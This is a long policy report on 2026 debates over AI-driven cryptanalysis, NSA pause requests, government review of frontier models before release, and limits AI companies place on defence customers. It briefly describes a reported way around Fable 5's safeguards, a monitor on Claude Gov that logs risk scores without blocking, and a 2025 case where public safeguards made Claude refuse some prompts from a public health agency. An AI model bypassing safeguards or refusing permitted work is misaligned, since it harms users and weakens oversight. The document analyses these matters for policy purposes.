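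Many people also confused the withheld findings with separate work that Anthropic had just published on lattices. In *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*, Dille and DiMolfetta (2026) describe that work as theoretical and no threat to current systems. Johnson reports that it concerns two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, and that the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM. So these algorithms may be somewhat weaker than experts thought, though still strong enough to use. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes that organisations should be able to change algorithms easily rather than rely on any one of them.

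### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to the article, the administration then asked them to pause, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

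A Reuters report the next day, carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who described proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

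| Claim | Evidence by 8 December |
|---|---|
| The companies found real weaknesses and told the government | Confirmed on the record by both companies; the NSA and British officials also confirm a discovery |
| The government asked for a pause | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Two unnamed sources in Geo News; VandeHei found it unclear whether all did |
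| Anthropic's work had been on hold since October | One unnamed source |
| The NSA has proposed new rules | Two unnamed sources, who did not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them |

These reports agree on the main point, but they may rely on some of the same people, so they may not be independent. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement, although they argued against slowing legitimate research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". His comments support a government role but do not confirm the request.

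The NSA responded on 8 December. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes its statement that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The agency said it was working with the companies against foreign intelligence services that were targeting their models, research and staff. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, describes this as pushing back on the reports of a pause. Both the denial and the reports could be true, because the agency denied slowing technology in general but did not address, in the statement Lotz quotes, whether it had asked for a halt to one kind of research.

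### The case for a pause

One argument against producing dangerous results is that they could be stolen. Outside experts doubt that any leading developer could keep out a capable state. This is a good reason to limit how many dangerous results a company creates and stores, but a less persuasive reason to stop producing them altogether, because a thief who took the model's weights could produce the results again.

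Another premise is that rivals can copy a discovery from very little information. Anthropic's AES work partly supports this. At first, Mythos Preview made no serious attempt on the cipher and reported that there was nothing easy left to find. It made progress only after a researcher prompted it to look for new ideas. If a rival's model behaves the same way, news that a weakness exists could be enough to make its operators persist. A pause would not undo the hint from the December announcements, but it could prevent further hints.

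The argument also holds only if no defence is readily available. This is largely true for the systems now in use. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses, need until 2027 to replace their own systems, and a hospital or a small bank will probably need longer.

### The case against a pause

Opponents reply that others will make the same discoveries. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and predicted that foreign companies would do whatever research Americans could not.

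Secrets of this kind have lasted before. IBM's designers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for attacking ciphers, but kept quiet after talks with the NSA. Academics did not publish the technique until around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed the company's earlier knowledge in 1994. But IBM kept the secret under two conditions that no longer hold: few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, and IBM had already designed its own cipher to resist the attack.

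The time gained by keeping a discovery secret depends on how far behind rival models are. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days, while Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks at six to seven months. If an American model first found a weakness in September 2026, a rival three months behind could find it in December, and one seven months behind could find it in April 2027. Both dates fall before Anthropic and OpenAI are due to finish migrating. These lags come from general and cyber tests, so they may not apply to cryptography, but they suggest that secrecy would delay rivals by months rather than years.

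The other main objection is that defenders need the research. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor and Turing Award winner, makes this case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She holds that rigorous testing makes cryptography stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she does not think the recent findings show that current encryption is failing, but does think they increase the need for adaptable defences.

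Her argument is most convincing for post-quantum algorithms. Governments are telling everyone to adopt these quickly, and a hidden weakness in one would be far easier to fix before the move. A pause that covered all cryptography would stop American companies from testing the systems people are moving to. Her argument is weaker for a ready-to-use attack on a cipher that organisations have already been told to replace, because the details would help attackers much more than they would help organisations that have already been warned.

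A pause also has drawbacks for the people doing the work. Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers feared the government would classify their research and forbid them to see it. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts expect research controls to harm national security.

The two sides disagree more about research than about publication. Anthropic and OpenAI are already withholding their methods, and Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure. A narrow rule could delay publication of practical attacks on ciphers in use while allowing tests of their replacements to continue.

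### The voluntary review of the early 1980s

The US government has tried to restrict sensitive research before. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing work on cryptography, a field once confined almost entirely to governments. An NSA employee warned an engineering society that such papers might break arms-export rules, and in 1978 the government briefly placed a secrecy order on a patent application by computer scientist George Davida.

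After protests, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, sought a compromise with universities. The American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 recommended a voluntary trial in which researchers could send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would consider disagreements, but the author could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing against any such restraint. Some researchers took part, and public cryptography continued to grow.

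The NSA's proposed "first look" at AI results resembles that review, but a pause is much stricter because it stops the research itself. The companies are also in a weaker position to refuse than a professor was in 1981. Anthropic lost the use of its best models for weeks in June under a government order, and all three companies need the government's goodwill on other matters, so they may feel pressure to accept a request even if it is formally voluntary.

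Reuters compares the proposed clearance requirement to the government's failed attempt in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption programs. Those controls limited tools that people used to protect themselves. The 2026 proposals target research that finds attacks, so they have a better security rationale, though the same research also helps defenders decide which tools to trust.

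The 1981 scheme had published terms and a way to contest the NSA's view, both of which the reported proposals appear to lack. A modern version could add a deadline for the agency's answer, since a rival may be only months behind. It could also include reviewers from allied countries, whose citizens depend on the same ciphers.

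## Government review before release

The NSA reportedly plans to see particular code-breaking discoveries first. The US government also examines whole models before public release, and by June 2026 it had been working with Anthropic on these tests for nearly two years. That month it also began restricting releases. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models because of a government order, and OpenAI offered its own to only about 20 companies in response to a White House request. The White House calls the process voluntary, but critics on the left and right call it licensing.

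### Four kinds of intervention

A government can influence a model's release in four main ways. They differ most in what happens when a company refuses to take part or officials don't respond.

| | How it starts | If the company refuses | If officials don't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The company lets government testers examine a model | It can still release the model | It can still release the model |
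| Review window | The company gives officials access for a fixed period before release | It can still release the model, unless a law makes the window compulsory | It can release the model when the period ends |
| Licence | The company applies for permission | It can't release the model | It can't release the model |
| Emergency order | Officials order the company to restrict a particular model | It breaks the law | The model stays available |

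A company with a 30-day review window could release a model on day 31 even if the government had not reviewed it, but a company that needed a licence would have to wait until it got one.

CAISI's agreements with five developers provide for voluntary testing, and Executive Order 14409 adds a voluntary review window. The June directive against Anthropic's models worked as an emergency order, though its legal basis was export control. Congress has not created a licence for releasing AI models. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are the hardest to classify, because the government requested them without issuing an order, but OpenAI released the model widely only after further government tests.

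### What the executive order says

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials.
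2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the designation. An unsigned draft had set the review period at 90 days, according to the privacy association IAPP.

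The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March could give partners access on 31 March. The order doesn't limit how long those partners might be the only users.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. The section therefore can't serve as the legal basis for such a requirement, but it doesn't stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, and a later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't use the order to sue over a review that lasted 60 days.

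The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Attackers could also target federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models.

### The June directive

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power, export controls, to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.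 The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier releases. CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, a few days of testing beforehand might have made the directive unnecessary.

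The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

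### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, the day the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) called this government vetting of AI products unprecedented.

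According to Gizmodo, an anonymous source told Axios that the government had acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI had concluded that the model's strongest version, Sol, was below the company's Critical level. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one. Both assessments can be true, because a model can resemble Mythos in some skills and still fall short of Critical.

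OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI. Just before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

### A framework that few people have read

The White House confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), would not say what it contained or who had seen it. Officials presented it to invited companies the next day. Companies had commented on an earlier draft, but attendees could not photograph or scan the final version, so the companies now rely largely on memory.

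Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part.

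The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and doesn't restrict them after release. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds alone. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but no developer can recall an open-weight model, so a check before release matters more for open models than closed ones. The exclusion is less risky if the best open models stay several months behind closed ones, because reviewers will usually have seen similar abilities already. Chinese developers of open models might also refuse to take part in reviews.

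Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to public release rather than early versions. The framework would therefore probably have missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. It also lacks a process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026).

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and proposes five tests for whether a review is fair. As far as outsiders can tell, the framework does poorly on all five.

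| Question | What De Mooy recommends | What was publicly known by October |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | An unclassified description of the abilities that trigger review | A classified cyber benchmark and reports of two undefined terms |
| How long can review last? | A fixed limit, after which the company can release the model unless officials invoke a specific law | Up to 30 days, with no published rule on extensions |
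| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | About 100 organisations had access in early August, under unpublished criteria |
| How can a developer object? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | No published appeal process |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction | No published reporting process |

In response to the need for secrecy, De Mooy argues that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A public list of the cyber tasks that trigger review would work similarly. It would reveal little to an attacker if it named kinds of ability, such as breaking into a hardened browser without help, and left out the test problems.

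Pressure to publish the framework has come from several sources. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a left-right coalition wants the text released and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can prepare for them during training, while a smaller rival has to guess. Semafor reports that some firms that officials didn't brief may decline to take part because they know too little about the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September and criticism of the framework from the nonprofit Protect Democracy.

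On 13 October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the text, which was still unpublished, prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

#### Models held back since August

Developers have also held back models voluntarily. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing, then released it in September to a limited set of organisations, with wider access due within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI scrapped a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Smith's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026). OpenAI made both decisions itself, so neither is evidence that the government blocked a release.

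The executive order doesn't require anyone to announce that a model is covered. A developer could therefore complete a review, or skip one, without the public finding out.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that government review before release amounts to licensing. The center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the president now determines what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. It adds that companies can't safely refuse, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also sees a "de facto licensing regime", but worries more about the burden on industry.

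The claim about standards goes further than the order. The NSA's benchmark determines whether a model qualifies for review, but the order sets no standard a model must meet to be released. Officials did influence what was acceptable in one case, when Anthropic worked with them on a stricter classifier for Fable 5 before they lifted the export controls. But that was a negotiation over one model, and other developers can't infer a general rule from it.

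There is better evidence that officials help decide who gets early access. The order directs them to select trusted partners together with developers, and Axios reported that the government had approved the companies in the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI said publicly only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean either notification or approval.

OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days because government officials asked it to. The White House is right that OpenAI made the final decision, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

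#### Could a company refuse?

The order sets no penalty for companies that don't take part, but the law firm Skadden warns that they may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The government has the most leverage over companies that want to sell to defence and intelligence agencies. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling those agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

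Anthropic's experience gave other developers a more immediate reason to cooperate. OpenAI agreed to the GPT-5.6 limits two weeks after the directive and said that complying was the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it did not feel free to release the model immediately.

However, the directive is weak evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing review. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, and there was no framework yet for it to reject. The center argues that the administration had other motives for singling out Anthropic, including their dispute over military contracts, but concedes that the action may have been legitimate. Developers could learn from June that even a company that cooperates can lose its product overnight, which gives them a reason to get explicit approval whether or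 not the law requires it.

In June and July, the process worked much like licensing for two companies. There is too little evidence since August to say whether it still does. The best test would come if a developer declined review and released a powerful closed model anyway. If the developer faced no consequences, the framework would be voluntary in practice as well as formally.

"Licensing in all but name" also makes the process sound more orderly than it is. A licensing law would normally specify which models need approval, how to apply and where to appeal. Under the current arrangement, developers face some of the restrictions of a licence without those protections.

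### The security case

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the order's purposes as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. A review before release serves the first two if officials can use what they learn. For example, if testers find that a model can break into a type of controller used by water utilities, they could warn the manufacturer and the utilities before millions of people get the model. An intelligence agency may also recognise a dangerous ability that the developer missed.

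This reasoning supports a short delay when officials have a specific danger to investigate or a fix to distribute. It gives less support to holding every covered model for the full 30 days. It also doesn't explain the June directive well, since several older models could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

### Costs to defenders and allies

OpenAI argued that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from "cyber defenders" and "global partners", among others. The August open letter on cyber defence also called for defenders to get the strongest models during major incidents. The order tries to address this concern by giving trusted partners early access, though other defenders still have to wait. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

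A full 30-day review before partners get a model would use up about 15% of the six- to seven-month head start that Epoch AI estimated. That may be worthwhile if officials find a serious problem with the model or its safeguards. Otherwise, defenders lose a month of work while attackers' tools keep improving.

Allied states had already learned from the June shutdown that Washington can cut off access to the models without warning. De Mooy notes that organisations relying on the models had no published criteria for a shutdown and no defined process for regaining access.

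The secret framework also leaves allies unsure of their future access. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), they will have to guess how the administration plans to carry out the policy, and people briefed on the framework couldn't say whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. This matters for safety as well as trade, because UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and a rule that excluded foreign governments would remove one of the most experienced testers.

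### What developers want instead

OpenAI and Anthropic both object to case-by-case intervention but have proposed different alternatives. When OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 preview, it wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". It objected to approval of individual customers, not to government testing. It agreed to the limits as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

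Anthropic has gone further and asked for a law. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

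The executive order's 30-day period delays a model's release, while Amodei's waiting period would delay its use inside the company. Amodei's proposal therefore addresses dangers that a review of nearly finished products would miss, such as a model speeding up AI research before anyone outside the company has examined it.

#### The leaked bill

A month earlier, on 16 October, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it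 would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

The court test would probably have kept Fable 5 online in June, because a report that the model could find minor flaws that older models could also find falls far short of proving imminent catastrophe. But the test could also protect a much more dangerous model. If officials learned that an unreleased model could break into many power-grid systems and that its safeguards had a serious gap, a judge might accept that the risk was catastrophic but not imminent, because nobody outside the developer would have used the model for an attack before release.

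The bill also puts the burden of proof on the government, which usually knows less about a model than its developer does. OpenAI took on the burden of proof itself when it restricted Astra because it couldn't rule out Critical capability. A court that required proof of danger would let a developer proceed under the same uncertainty.

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress could instead give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Officials could then act within a day in a real emergency, and a company could challenge a mistake soon afterwards. This seems better suited to fast-moving cyber threats than a trial before the restriction, provided the restriction expires unless a judge extends it.

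#### Criticism from opposite sides

Safety advocates have criticised both the government's framework and Anthropic's bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected that only technology companies knew what was in the framework, which it called "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public", Fortune (2026) reported in August. The group wants federal rules that are public and enforceable.

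David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to control. The concern is reasonable because large developers can handle resident evaluators and long waiting periods more easily than a new competitor can. A law could reduce the problem by applying only to the most capable models and by having the government pay for the tests.

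But the same objection applies to the administration's own framework, and those allowed to read it have mostly been large companies. A published law would at least let small developers see whether it favoured their rivals.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, so they know most of their obligations in advance. The penalties for violations are large. Levi and colleagues say that data protection authorities in the EU and Britain may also expect developers to consult them before releasing a model that poses a high risk to individuals.

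Britain relies on voluntary testing by UK AISI. Levi and colleagues think this gives government a more institutionalised role than the American framework does, and they call the American framework comparatively light-touch. That label fits the text of the executive order, but not the directive that took Fable 5 offline.

China's proposed controls apply to exports rather than domestic release. In October 2026 the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need a licence to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies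 licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The American directive in June restricted access over the internet, which China's draft leaves open. Most of Anthropic's foreign customers used Fable 5 that way and never held a copy, so a rule like China's would have let them keep using it.

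## Limits companies place on defence and intelligence customers

A developer can set use limits, which forbid customers, including governments, from using its models in certain ways. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two use limits from its work for the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department responded by shutting the company out of defence contracts, and the two sides were still in court in late November.

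Use limits apply even when nobody doubts a customer's identity or skill, whereas a developer can relax the classifiers on its public models for an agency it trusts. For example, Anthropic's terms for the department permitted offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans.

### Rules, blocks and rights to inspect

The simplest use limit is a written ban on certain uses, which the customer agrees to follow. If the customer breaks it, the company can complain, sue or end the contract, but only once it finds out.

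A company can block a forbidden use technically by training the model to refuse it or by running a classifier that intercepts the request. A block doesn't depend on the customer's honesty, but it responds to the wording of a request and can't check the legal authority behind it. In 2025, safeguards meant for the general public caused the commercial version of Claude to refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

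A right to inspect or withdraw lets the company examine records of use, place staff alongside the customer, or stop supplying the model. Withdrawal works quickly when the company controls the servers, as when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June. If the customer holds its own copy, the company can withhold the next version, but the customer can keep using the old one.

### What a company can see on a classified network

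A classified network is isolated from the public internet, and only people with security clearance can use it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail what Anthropic can do once its models are on such a network.

The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. After Anthropic delivers a model to the department or one of its main contractors, the company can't read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. To change how the model behaves, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers would test before approving.

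This account relies on Anthropic's own evidence, but the government had strong reason to dispute it and offered no evidence against it. Scientific American had asked whether Anthropic could enforce its ethical limits once its models ran inside military networks. On this evidence, Anthropic could train a model to refuse some requests before delivery, but it would not learn that the department had broken a rule unless someone told it.

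OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement that leaves the company with more control.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms | Cloud servers only, not devices such as drones |
| Can the company see how the department uses it? | No | OpenAI says it can independently verify that its limits hold |
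| Can the company block a request? | Only through refusals trained into the model | Yes, through classifiers that it runs and updates |
| What do company staff do? | Respond to the department's feedback | Engineers and safety researchers with clearance help the government |
| Can the company withdraw the model? | It can't shut down a delivered model | It can end the contract if the department breaks the terms |

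OpenAI published this description a day after reaching the agreement, so it shows what the company planned, not how well the controls have worked. It also doesn't explain what having staff "in the loop" means. In a hypothetical case, if the department sent 100,000 requests a day and ten cleared employees could each read 200, they would see 2 per cent of the traffic. Classifiers would have to select the requests for them to read, and any misuse the classifiers missed would probably go unnoticed.

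### The terms each company offers

Anthropic's terms allow most military and intelligence work. By January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The two exceptions were mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. His example was that the government buys records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records on a massive scale. He said current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement,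 and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. Better technology could therefore remove the limit on autonomous weapons, but it would make the limit on surveillance more important.

OpenAI's announcement rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The limits in the contract wording OpenAI published are narrower. The contract lets the department use the model "for all lawful purposes" and forbids using it to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If department policy let a weapon fire without a human decision, this clause wouldn't forbid using the model to direct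 it.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the department couldn't avoid the limits by loosening its own rules. But the published excerpt gives a version date only for the department's directive on autonomous weapons. The general reference to department policy has no date, which could lead to a dispute over which version applies.

The surveillance terms became stricter within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only as far as existing legal authorities did. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added clause that forbids deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

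Google once made a broader public pledge than either company did. Its 2018 AI Principles, which followed employee protests over a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed those pledges in February 2025 and promised instead to use appropriate human oversight and follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A company can change its principles without the customer's agreement, which it would need to change a contract.

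On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services, which allows the department to use a model for whatever the law permits. New defence contracts with Google, or with xAI, which makes the Grok models, have to start from that standard. Hegseth's memorandum does not settle whether a supplier can negotiate additional safeguards, as OpenAI did.

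### From contract talks to a blacklist

The dispute began before Hegseth's memorandum. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department were discussing how to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. From December, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract wording.

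Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier to protect its systems from sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security while also treating its product as essential.

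The department publicly denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. DW reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides might be defining "surveillance" and "autonomous" differently. If "surveillance" means only what the law already forbids, a ban adds no new limit, and the analysis of lawfully purchased data can continue. Anthropic said it rejected a late compromise because the draft included "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

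The department also feared that Anthropic wanted a say in live operations. According to Michael, the company's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the use limits. Still, the department's concern had some basis. If only the company can grant exceptions, it has influence over an operation, but allowing no exceptions could make the rule too rigid in an emergency.

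Amodei publicly refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to defence.

OpenAI reached an agreement that day. It said it opposed the designation and had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had noticed how the government treated Anthropic. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in a news report. That criticism is too broad, since classifiers run by OpenAI could stop some requests that Anthropic would never have seen. But OpenAI's original wording mostly repeated legal limits, while Anthropic's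 limits would also have barred some lawful uses.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, although he had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat in a memorandum.

Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. The threat of such losses alone might make a smaller company drop a use limit.

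### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth had made two designations under separate laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the one based on a 2010 defence procurement law in a federal district court in California. The other rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), and Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Both cases are separate from the export-control directive that took Anthropic's models offline in June.

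| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Declined to suspend the second designation, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | California district court | Final judgment for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

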